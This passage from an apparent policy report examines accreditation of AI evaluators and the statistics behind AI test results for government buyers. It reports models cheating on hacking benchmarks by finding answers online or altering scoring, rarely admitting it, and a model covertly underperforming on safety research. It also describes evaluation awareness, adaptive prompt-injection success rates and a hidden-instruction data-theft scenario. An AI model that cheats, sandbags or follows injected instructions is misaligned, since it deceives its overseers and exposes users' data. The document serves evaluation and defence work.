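The department also had trouble supervising the accreditor. In January 2025 its inspector general reported that the department had not effectively carried out the process for authorising assessment firms. Eighteen months later the department suspended the phase of CMMC that depended on those firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it needs far fewer assessments than CMMC. But if every agency wanted an accredited evaluator to test its own agents and chatbots, as the difference between a model and a system suggests it should, the number of assessments would be closer to CMMC's.

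### Singapore's accredited AI testers

On 18 May 2026, Singapore's government announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP), which Singapore calls the first of its kind in Asia. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the media and technology regulator IMDA, created the programme. According to EDB (2026), the country's economic development agency, the government said the scheme was needed because nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm, so businesses had trouble finding one.

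Under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check the particular testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. They also check the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again.

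The foundation launched the scheme on 14 October and accredited five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. In AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that accreditation covers specific competencies and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. This limit follows the practice for accrediting laboratories and is the scheme's best feature.

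Other features of the scheme are weaker evidence of competence. The criteria include a commitment to do business in Singapore, which has nothing to do with competence. The foundation offers accredited firms introductions to customers and wants to build the industry, so it has a reason to be generous with accreditation. The foundation describes no exercise in which all applicants test the same system, so the scheme appears to lack the part of accreditation that shows whether a laboratory gets the right answer. Singapore's national accreditation body, which accredits the ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, doesn't run AI TAP.

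The programme covers applications that use generative AI, such as a hospital's assistant or a bank's chatbot. Its published scope does not mention testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It excludes emergent risks, differences in deployment, risks from connecting the AI to other companies' systems, and any changes after the test. A government office that connects a model to its email and case files would worry about these things.

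Accreditation may come to cover some of what it now excludes. A separate trial by the foundation and IMDA had tested 30 applications, some of them agents, from 14 sectors by May 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). On the day the first accreditations came out, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that the kit covers not only the final result but also the tools an agent used, the information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. If the foundation adds those checks to its criteria, accreditation will be more useful to an agency.

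CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched a narrower scheme in August. The scheme assesses a firm's staff, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The firm must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (attacking a client's computers, with permission, to find weaknesses) or apply for both accreditations together. Its tests must cover the whole AI system, including the system's instructions, data sources, memory and tools.

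CREST's scheme is probably the closest available fit for a government email assistant. It covers security, where an attack either works or doesn't, and it builds on a trade that has existed for decades. An agency would learn little from it about whether a firm can judge the assistant's advice.

### A draft standard for the tests themselves

An accreditation body needs a written method to check a laboratory against. ISO and IEC are developing one that Singapore proposed, ISO/IEC 42119-8. It covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, for systems that take in and produce text, such as chatbots and summarisers. According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), others will be able to reproduce and compare the results.

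BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence* says the planned specification will describe what a good assessment should achieve, but won't directly set numerical requirements such as a minimum number of prompts. Two accredited laboratories could therefore both follow it, and might word their reports identically, even if one used 50 prompts and the other used 5,000. If neither saw a failure, the first could rule out only failure rates above about 6%, while the second could rule out rates above about 0.06%.

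Leaving out the numbers is understandable, since the right number depends on the risk and any fixed figure would soon be outdated. An agency can set its own figure in the contract, but then the standard would make reports easier to read without making the results comparable.

The proposal also restricts red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes poisoned training data. It is at an early stage, and ISO lists it as an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft. It is to be a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard.

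### Why Britain decided to wait

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies selling AI assurance, a broad term for checking and communicating whether AI systems can be trusted. The market was worth about £1 billion, but the government could not tell how good the services were. The roadmap cited a report that found up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

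Officials considered accrediting the firms, certifying their processes, and certifying individual professionals. They thought accreditation could give good firms a mark of quality and help them sell abroad. But few standards existed to accredit anyone against, and firms' services varied so much that general requirements would be hard to write. Certifying processes could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and would make it harder for firms to change their methods. It can also be slow and expensive. According to the roadmap, certification under the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off.

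The government therefore started with the people who do AI assurance. A consortium launched in June 2026 is writing a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills they need, and certification will probably begin with AI auditors, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Progress has been slow. A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that there was still no agreed list of skills and no professional body to set standards.

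I expect skilled people to matter more than a firm's paperwork, but certifying them is hard for the same reason. An examiner can't judge whether a candidate can test an AI agent without knowing what a good test looks like. Britain's new Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, may matter more than the consortium because it works on the measurements themselves.

### Three institutes test the same model

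The international network of AI safety institutes has come nearest to proficiency testing for AI in its three joint exercises. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores, in per cent:

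| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Singapore and the United States had shown the model the same eight worked examples before each mathematics question, but their scores still differed by 6.5 points. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the difference to how their software extracted the model's final answer and how long they let it write. A laboratory working alone might have published a score of 89.9 without learning that these choices affected it.

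The gap in reading comprehension scores came from a deliberate difference in method. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other teams used basic ones. The American and British scores differ by 9.4 points, with stated margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4. Laboratories often compare two results by dividing the difference by the combined margin, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and expect an answer of no more than about 1. For these two institutes, the answer is about 19, because the margins covered chance variation within each set-up but not the much larger effect of the choice of set-up.

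These were easy tests with a known right answer to each question, and three well-funded government teams met weekly to discuss them. Private firms testing an agent for misbehaviour under separate confidential contracts would very likely differ more in their results.

The network's second exercise, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes, covered safeguards in nine languages besides English.

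The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents and showed how much harder they are to judge. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two other AI models marked the agents' behaviour on about 1,500 tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and people then checked the marks. The two models disagreed with the human checkers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were more lenient.

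Even the definition of a pass was debatable. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed if it obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a file, but also if it refused the user's harmless request. On some vaguely worded tasks, it failed if it couldn't operate the tools. The pass rate of roughly 40% in English therefore doesn't mean that the agents acted harmfully in the other 60% of cases. A laboratory that counted only harmful actions as failures would have judged the same agents much safer on the same transcripts.

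In most of this exercise, Singapore ran the main tests while the other countries mostly translated tasks and checked the results, so that part wasn't proficiency testing. In a separate part on hacking, British, Australian and EU teams ran the same two models with common settings. Faults in the simulated computers turned up in 13 to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the testers may have caused some of the low scores. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. The United States did not take part in the 2025 test of agents.

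### Accredit now, or settle the methods first?

The case for delaying accreditation is that it would certify skill at something nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Agencies would mistake an evaluator's accreditation for an assurance about the AI, much as they misread FedRAMP's "authorization". Early rules can also shut out good evaluators. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's adviser on telecommunications policy, warns that credentials which are too strict or too concentrated could artificially restrict the supply of evaluators. A firm like PwC can easily produce quality manuals, but a specialist group of 20 researchers without one may find more faults. Rules set early may also change after assessors have begun preparing for them, as happened in 2021 when the Pentagon replaced CMMC's five-level design with three levels.

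Supporters of accrediting now reply that testing methods won't become standard on their own. A firm that applies has to write down its methods, and an assessor who reads several applications will see where firms differ and where the guidelines are vague. Singapore's accreditations last only a year, so mistakes in the criteria needn't last long. NTIA quotes research on audits in other industries which "strongly supports training, standardization, and accreditation" for outside AI auditors. Agencies are already buying AI tests, and without accreditation they will probably choose testers by price or reputation.

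The joint exercises support part of each argument. They show that even government experts had not settled on methods, but also that comparing results can fix a fault within weeks. The institutes achieved this without accrediting anybody. The useful part was the comparison, which neither Singapore's scheme nor Britain's consortium appears to include.

It would make sense to start by regularly comparing evaluators' results, then accredit evaluators only for tests on which competent teams get similar results. Tests of whether a model resists known hidden instructions in a standard simulated office could qualify fairly soon, because the attack either succeeds or fails and many teams can run the same cases. Accreditation for tests of whether a model hides its abilities should wait. In the meantime, an agency can treat accreditation from CREST or Singapore as a reason to shortlist a firm, then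 ask for a sample report and the names of the people who will do the work. NTIA suggests that openness about an auditor's methods and goals may be the most important check on quality.

### Planting faults on purpose

An experiment could show whether accreditation identifies better evaluators. A government institute would build a dozen AI systems, such as an email assistant and a benefits chatbot, and plant faults in most of them. The chatbot might apply last year's income limit, or the assistant might forward files whenever a message contained a certain phrase. Because the institute planted the faults, it would know what evaluators should find, which is almost never known in ordinary AI testing.

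Accredited and unaccredited firms would then test the systems with the same access and time. The institute would count the planted faults each firm found and the false alarms it raised on the clean systems. If the accredited firms did clearly better, agencies would have good reason to require accreditation. If they only produced tidier reports, accreditation would reflect how well firms document their work. If the accredited firms disagreed widely, the testing methods would need work before anyone relied on accreditation.

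Repeating the exercise a year later would test the claim that accreditation helps to create methods. If it does, the accredited firms' results should move closer to each other and to the truth faster than those of firms that took part in the comparisons but never sought accreditation.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and firms that know they are in an experiment will try harder than usual. The institute could reduce this extra effort by having an ordinary agency submit some of the systems as normal paid jobs. Singapore is well placed to run the experiment first because it has five accredited firms, a government AI safety institute and a trial that already pairs testers with real applications.

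## Are test results sound enough for a standard?

Even an independent and competent evaluator can give an agency a test result that shows less than it seems to. Suppose a contract requires that no more than 1% of attempts to hijack an email assistant succeed, and the evaluator reports a success rate of 0.5%. The agency should check four things about this result before it accepts the assistant.

A test is valid if it measures what the contract is about, here whether an outsider can make the assistant do harm. It is precise if chance alone could have moved the result only slightly, and repeatable if another run would give about the same figure. The test also has to be relevant to the place of use, because the assistant may behave differently with the agency's own files and tools.

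Even a simple count can have problems with validity. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 frontier models by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and code. The contestants made 271,588 different attempts. They could see how the model responded before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those judged. The paper uses all attempts, which is reasonable, but a contract that limited the success rate to 5% would have to specify which attempts to count.

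In most of the contest's 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it also stayed hidden from the user. If the model sent the attacker a file and then told the user about it, the attack counted as a failure. This rule suited the research, because users usually see only an agent's final reply. But an agency would still have lost the file, so the contest's rates probably understate how often the models did what the attacker wanted. Evaluators don't yet have settled terms for such distinctions, but NIST (2026) has drafted a common vocabulary for attacks on AI agents and is taking comments until 18 December.

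### Performance on the test and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two ways people use a benchmark score. They can use it to measure benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, or generalised accuracy, which is performance on the much larger set of similar questions that the test represents. An agency nearly always cares about generalised accuracy, because its staff won't be asking the test questions.

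The two figures usually have similar values but different margins of error. If a benchmark has n questions and the evaluator runs each one k times, the variance of the average score, as an estimate of generalised accuracy, is roughly

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

Here σ_b² measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and σ_w² measures how much its results vary when it gets the same question again. Only the σ_w² term matters for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed.

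Suppose a model gets 90% right on 200 questions, with a variance of 0.06 between questions (σ_b²) and 0.03 between runs on the same question (σ_w²). After one run, the 95% margin is about ±2.4 points for benchmark accuracy and ±4.2 points for generalised accuracy. Ten runs reduce the benchmark margin to ±0.8 points, but the generalised margin only falls to ±3.5. Further runs would barely reduce the generalised margin, so the evaluator would need more questions.

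CAISI's science scores for GLM-5.2 and its rivals come from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, so a score near 91% has a margin of about ±4 points as a measure of generalised accuracy. Under a rule requiring 91%, GLM-5.2 (91.4%) and Mythos Preview (92.9%) would have passed and Opus 4.8 (90.9%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (90.4%) would have failed, though the differences could easily be due to which questions the test happened to include. NIST's *New Report* warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

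AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they mean, and it demonstrates a method called a generalised linear mixed model on results from 22 frontier models. The method resembles the formula CAISI used to rank DeepSeek's model. It often gives narrower margins of error than simple averages do, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

The same method shows whether errors repeat. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid, but their results on the same problem varied more between runs for the arguments than for the tables. If a benefits office's chatbot always gets the same few rules wrong, the office could send questions about those rules to a person. If the errors change from run to run, staff can't know in advance which answers to check, and a test that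 asks each question only once won't reveal the problem.

Using test results in a standard assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. An office can get close to that by drawing its questions at random from those the public has asked. It should also measure how often its own staff get them wrong, because a chatbot's error rate means little without something to compare it to. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has pointed out that many evaluations lack such baselines and that some published results omit error bars.

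### What 300 clean trials show

Security requirements usually concern rare events, so an evaluator may see no successful attacks at all. That doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If each attack has a chance p of success and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

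(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean trials show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. One success in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. To allow for one success and still show a rate below 1%, an evaluator needs about 475 trials.

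The bound holds only if the trials are independent. An evaluator who runs 30 different attacks ten times each has 300 trials. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, those trials provide little more information than 30 would, and the bound is nearer 10%.

Repeating a test until it comes out well can also produce a misleading result. A model that falls for 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If its vendor can run the test 20 times and report only the best result, the chance of a clean report rises to about 63%. Evaluators should therefore report every run and decide in advance when to stop. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. This saves money without favouring a good result, as long as precision is the only reason to stop.

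According to Anthropic's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, hidden instructions failed in all 129 scenarios in which its Opus 5 model operated a web browser. If those scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%. This is an excellent result, but 129 trials are too few to show that the rate is below 1%.

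### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Real attackers look for attacks that the test left out and reuse any that work, so running more of the tested attacks doesn't help against these attackers.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, measured how large the difference can be. NIST's *Technical Blog* describes its tests of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to attack. The tests used AgentDojo, a free set of simulated tasks in an office, a travel service, a chat system and a bank. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the American and British institutes then used some of the office tasks to devise attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked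 in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agency's system.

Attacks succeed more often when they can be repeated. The institute took five malicious tasks on which attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked, so attacks on at least one task must have failed nearly every time. The average doesn't show this difference between tasks, or how much harm each task would do. Making the agent download and run a malicious program was very dangerous and often worked, while stealing and deleting the user's largest files seldom did.

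Later models have resisted attacks better but show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a strong attack got through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time. The figure rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, those figures would have been about 38% and 99%. An agency therefore can't calculate the danger from repeated attacks using a single-attempt score, so the evaluator has to test repeated attacks directly.

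In the public contest, Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models, 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. So Opus 4.5 has published rates of 0.5%, 4.7% and 63%, which could all be correct. The model would pass or fail a requirement for "an attack success rate below 1%" depending on who attacked it and how many tries they had.

Even at a rate of 0.5%, an attacker who can send emails for free would need only about 200 attempts on average to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. However, contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The researchers warn that their rates don't show how often attacks would succeed in the real world. The rates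 also don't set an upper limit on what a well-funded intelligence service could do, since the contest lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes.

These contests can still improve ordinary evaluations. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore collect attacks that have beaten the most resistant models and try them on any product an agency wants to buy. The evaluator would have to keep updating the collection. On a later Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded after 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, according to The Decoder.

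### The same model in a different place

A model's resistance to attack can depend as much on where it runs as on which model it is. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on the success rate. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An agency that relied only on the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of an agent that operates its case-management system through a graphical interface.

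Opus 4.8 came out later but looks more vulnerable to attack in coding. An automated attacker that adapted to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. VentureBeat puts the figure for a browser at 31% before safeguards. The higher coding figure may well reflect a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model, but a buyer who compared the two published numbers couldn't tell which.

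NIST's ARIA programme aims to test AI in conditions closer to real use. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes three layers: tests of whether the system performs as advertised, attacks on it, and field tests in which people use it in realistic scenarios. Field tests can show, for example, that staff misread a cautious answer as a firm one, which no benchmark would reveal. But a standard can't yet base a precise limit on ARIA's results, because NIST says in its report on the pilot that it is still developing ways to carry the measurement uncertainty through to the final scores.

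### Shortcuts and leaked questions

An agent can score well by finding an answer in a way the test's designers didn't intend. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how CAISI built an AI tool to search its past test records for such cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, the tool found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the answer or a walkthrough on the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, it also found agents looking up code. Earlier, METR had seen models alter the tests or the scoring program.

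If an agent tried each of the 40 puzzles once, three false successes would add 7.5 percentage points to its score, more than the gap between many competing models.

By July 2026, UK AISI had used hacking puzzles to test five models for cheating: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. All five attempted to cheat, CyberScoop reports. When asked afterwards, the models admitted going outside the task and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026), and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

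Somebody has to read the records of what the agents did. If an agent cheats in one test out of 100, a person who checks 50 records at random has a 60% chance of missing it. NIST advises evaluators to use AI tools to search all the records, and to describe their review when they report results. These tools also make mistakes. In the 2025 joint exercise between governments, AI judges disagreed with human checkers about a quarter of the time.

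A model can also score higher than it should because it saw the questions during training. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this with about 1,200 new arithmetic problems, written to match a popular public benchmark in style and difficulty. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, reports that some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the public problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. The best models of the time hardly dropped, so having seen the questions doesn't explain every high score.

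NIST's response is to keep its test questions private. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Unpublished questions are probably the best protection available, but they become less effective as evaluators send them to developers' servers. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined should help, because it covers evaluations that protect both the developer's secrets and the test owner's data.

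### When a model recognises the test

A safety inspector learns less from a visit that the factory expects, and something similar may be true of AI models. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. (An alignment test checks whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.)

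The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently because it considered that it might be in a test. But it does mean that a good score can't establish how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases but considers in 960 of them that they might be tests. The 3/n bound on its rate of bad behaviour in tests is 0.3%. For behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test, only the other 40 cases count, and the bound is about 7.5%. Even that is optimistic, because those 40 cases aren't a random sample of ordinary work, and a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

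This is likely to get harder. UK AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning, which gives evaluators less to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

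A model may also perform worse than it can. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's drop was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

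The study covers one model and one kind of work, so it doesn't show that models generally hold back in tests of dangerous skills. But an evaluator who had seen only the 10% figure would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third. In tests of dangerous skills, a score lowered by underperformance is a worse error than one inflated by cheating, because it makes a capable model look harmless. OpenAI could find the gap because it gave the model matched tasks under two descriptions, whereas an evaluator who uses only one has no second score for comparison.

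### How much a model helps a person

Some safety requirements concern what people can do with a model's help. Researchers measure this with an uplift study, usually a randomised trial. They give one group access to the model, give the other only ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare how well both do the same task. The design also works for useful tasks, so the State Department could use it to check whether its chatbot really saves people two hours a week.

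For dangerous tasks, a trial can test whether people can carry out the work, as well as what they know. People with chemistry degrees did better on Scale AI's DualChem test with AI, but the test had only written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

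The trial was too small to show that the models gave no help. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval puts the AI group's completion rate between about a fifth of the internet group's rate and almost three times that rate. Researchers would need around 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

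The trial is still much better evidence than a chemistry quiz. It shows that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, an outcome some people had feared. But the models were already out of date when the results appeared in February 2026, and the participants were novices, so the trial can't show how much a newer model would help a trained biologist.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a framework from the social sciences that separates four kinds of validity. Statistical validity requires, among other things, enough participants. Internal validity means that the AI caused the difference, which would be doubtful if people in the internet group secretly used a chatbot. Construct validity means that the laboratory tasks represent the harm officials fear. External validity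 means that the result would hold for other people, places and models. The paper also adds a principle on transparency and repeatability.

Randomised controlled trials of AI models have problems that most drug trials don't. A drug stays the same during a study, but a developer may update a model halfway through. Participants limited to the "ordinary" internet may also see AI answers in their search results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines these difficulties and possible solutions. The American government's method is also unfinished. CAISSI's guidance, SP 2400-801, is still the draft that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November, so an agency that wrote it into a contract today would be relying on a text that may change.

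### Which results can support a numerical limit

The evidence is much stronger for some claims than for others:

| Claim about a model or product | What a test result can support now | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| It answers a known type of question correctly | A numerical limit, with a margin of error | Better ways to mark open-ended answers would extend this to more tasks |
| It resists a fixed set of known attacks | A numerical limit, for those attacks only | Regular additions to the set would keep the limit useful |
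| It resists attackers who adapt | Rejecting or ranking products; approval is a judgement | An agreed amount of attacker time and access, and proof that results predict real attacks |
| It lacks a dangerous skill | A judgement, though a genuine success does show the skill | A dependable way to detect underperformance |
| It behaves as well in use as in tests | A judgement | Tests that a model can't distinguish from real use, or reliable evidence from inside the model |
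| It gives a wrongdoer little extra help | A judgement | Larger trials that researchers repeat with new models |

Limits on accuracy are the easiest to defend. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, in its draft guidance on automated benchmarks (AI 800-2), considers these tests best suited to structured, stable tasks with checkable answers. Answering questions about travel rules fits that description well, but summarizing a long policy debate doesn't, because competent people would disagree about which summary is best. Even for suitable tasks, the methods are young. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

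For adaptive attacks and dangerous skills, a bad test result is more informative than a good one. If a test team hijacks an assistant in an afternoon, the agency has good reason to reject it, regardless of the statistics. If the team fails, the agency learns only that this team failed with the time and access it had. Such a test is still useful, and a contract could require it by setting the number of testers, days and attempts. But an official who approves the product because the team failed is assuming that real attackers won't be much better than the testers, and the test report should make this clear.

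Claims about how a model behaves when nobody is testing it are the least ready to be expressed as a number. Evidence from inside the model might eventually help, but according to NIST, CAISI still lists it as an open question when a model's reasoning and internal activity give more reliable measurements than its outputs alone.

Agencies could supply much of the missing evidence themselves. They could record how often hidden instructions reach their assistants, how often the assistants follow them, and what share of sampled answers are wrong, then compare those rates with the scores the same products earned before purchase. If products with better scores also did better in service, the case for numerical limits on adaptive attacks would be much stronger. If the scores predicted little, agencies would know to stop paying for the tests. The comparison would miss attacks that nobody noticed,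 so agencies would also have to run harmless test attacks on their own assistants periodically and count how many worked.

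## How a test result becomes a government requirement

A test result becomes a requirement only when someone with power over a purchase or a network attaches a consequence to it, such as refusing to sign the contract or switching the system off. The agency first has to name the harm it wants to prevent, because a precise threshold won't help if it names the wrong one. It then has to state a claim that a test can check, choose a measure, set a threshold, write all this into a standard or contract, decide whether to authorise the system, and define what triggers a new test.

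### A benefits office and a hidden instruction

Suppose a benefits office receives 400,000 documents a year from claimants, such as payslips, tenancy agreements and doctors' letters. It wants an AI agent to read each one, copy the relevant facts into the case file and email the claimant if a page is missing. The agent can search the office's case database and send email. A thief could make a false claim and upload a payslip that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to collect other people's bank details and email them to an outside address.

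The office first names the harm in this particular use, specifically enough that the tester knows where to look. "Personal data about someone other than the claimant leaves the office because of an instruction in an uploaded document" is specific enough to test, while "The AI might be insecure" is too vague. Other harms need their own claims and tests. For example, a hidden line in the document could instruct the agent to record the claimant's income as zero, which would leak nothing but cost the office money.

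The testable claim might be that this version of the agent, with these instructions and permissions, does not send or display another person's data when it reads a document with a hidden instruction of a listed type. The office has to decide in advance how to score ambiguous cases. For example, if the agent writes an email disclosing the data and a filter blocks it, the system passes even though the model failed. The office mainly cares about the system, but it should record the model's failure because the filter won't catch everything.

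The obvious measure is the attack success rate. The tester should count successes from the database log and the outgoing mail, since the agent's account of what it did may be wrong. The office also needs to know what share of clean documents the agent handles correctly, because an agent that refused to read anything would have an attack success rate of zero.

Suppose the office sets the threshold at 1%. The tester hides instructions in 300 documents, and the agent follows none of them. The trials are independent, so the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 1%, and the agent passes.

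Nobody knows how many real documents will contain hidden instructions. If one in 1,000 does, the agent will read 400 of them a year. If the hidden instructions in 1% of those succeeded, the agent would leak data about four times a year, with only about a 2% chance of a year without a leak. The true success rate could be far below 1%, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

The office can also work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. Say it wants no more than a 5% chance of any leak in a year with *m* attacked documents. Then the success rate *p* has to satisfy

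(1 − p)ᵐ ≥ 0.95, so p ≤ 0.051/m

and the number of clean trials needed to show this with 95% confidence is

n ≈ 3/p ≈ 58m

For 400 attacked documents, the test needs about 23,000 trials with no successful attack. A computer could run them, but a tester would struggle to write 23,000 attacks that differ enough to count as independent. The number of trials also doubles if the number of attacked documents doubles, and the office doesn't control how many documents are attacked, because thieves who find an attack that works will share it.

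The office can do much more to limit the size of each leak. If the agent can search the whole database, one successful instruction could expose every claimant. If it can open only the file of the person who sent the document, and can email only the address already on that file, the thief gets only his own file. This removes most of the harm, even though the attack succeeds just as often. The file may still contain a former partner's new address, which could put that person in danger, but the office can keep such details where the agent can't read them.

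The test is still useful with these limits in place. Someone has to check that the limits hold, and they don't prevent the false income, because writing facts into the file is the agent's job.

Next, the rule goes into the contract. A useful clause would specify the version, the permissions, the attacks, the number of trials, the number of successful attacks allowed, who runs the test and what follows a failure. If the contract allows no leaks in 300 trials, an agent with a true leak rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the office's 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of failing. If the contract allows one leak in 475 trials, the office gets the same assurance that the rate is below 1%, and the same agent passes about 92% of the time. The office has to choose between these rules before anyone sees a result.

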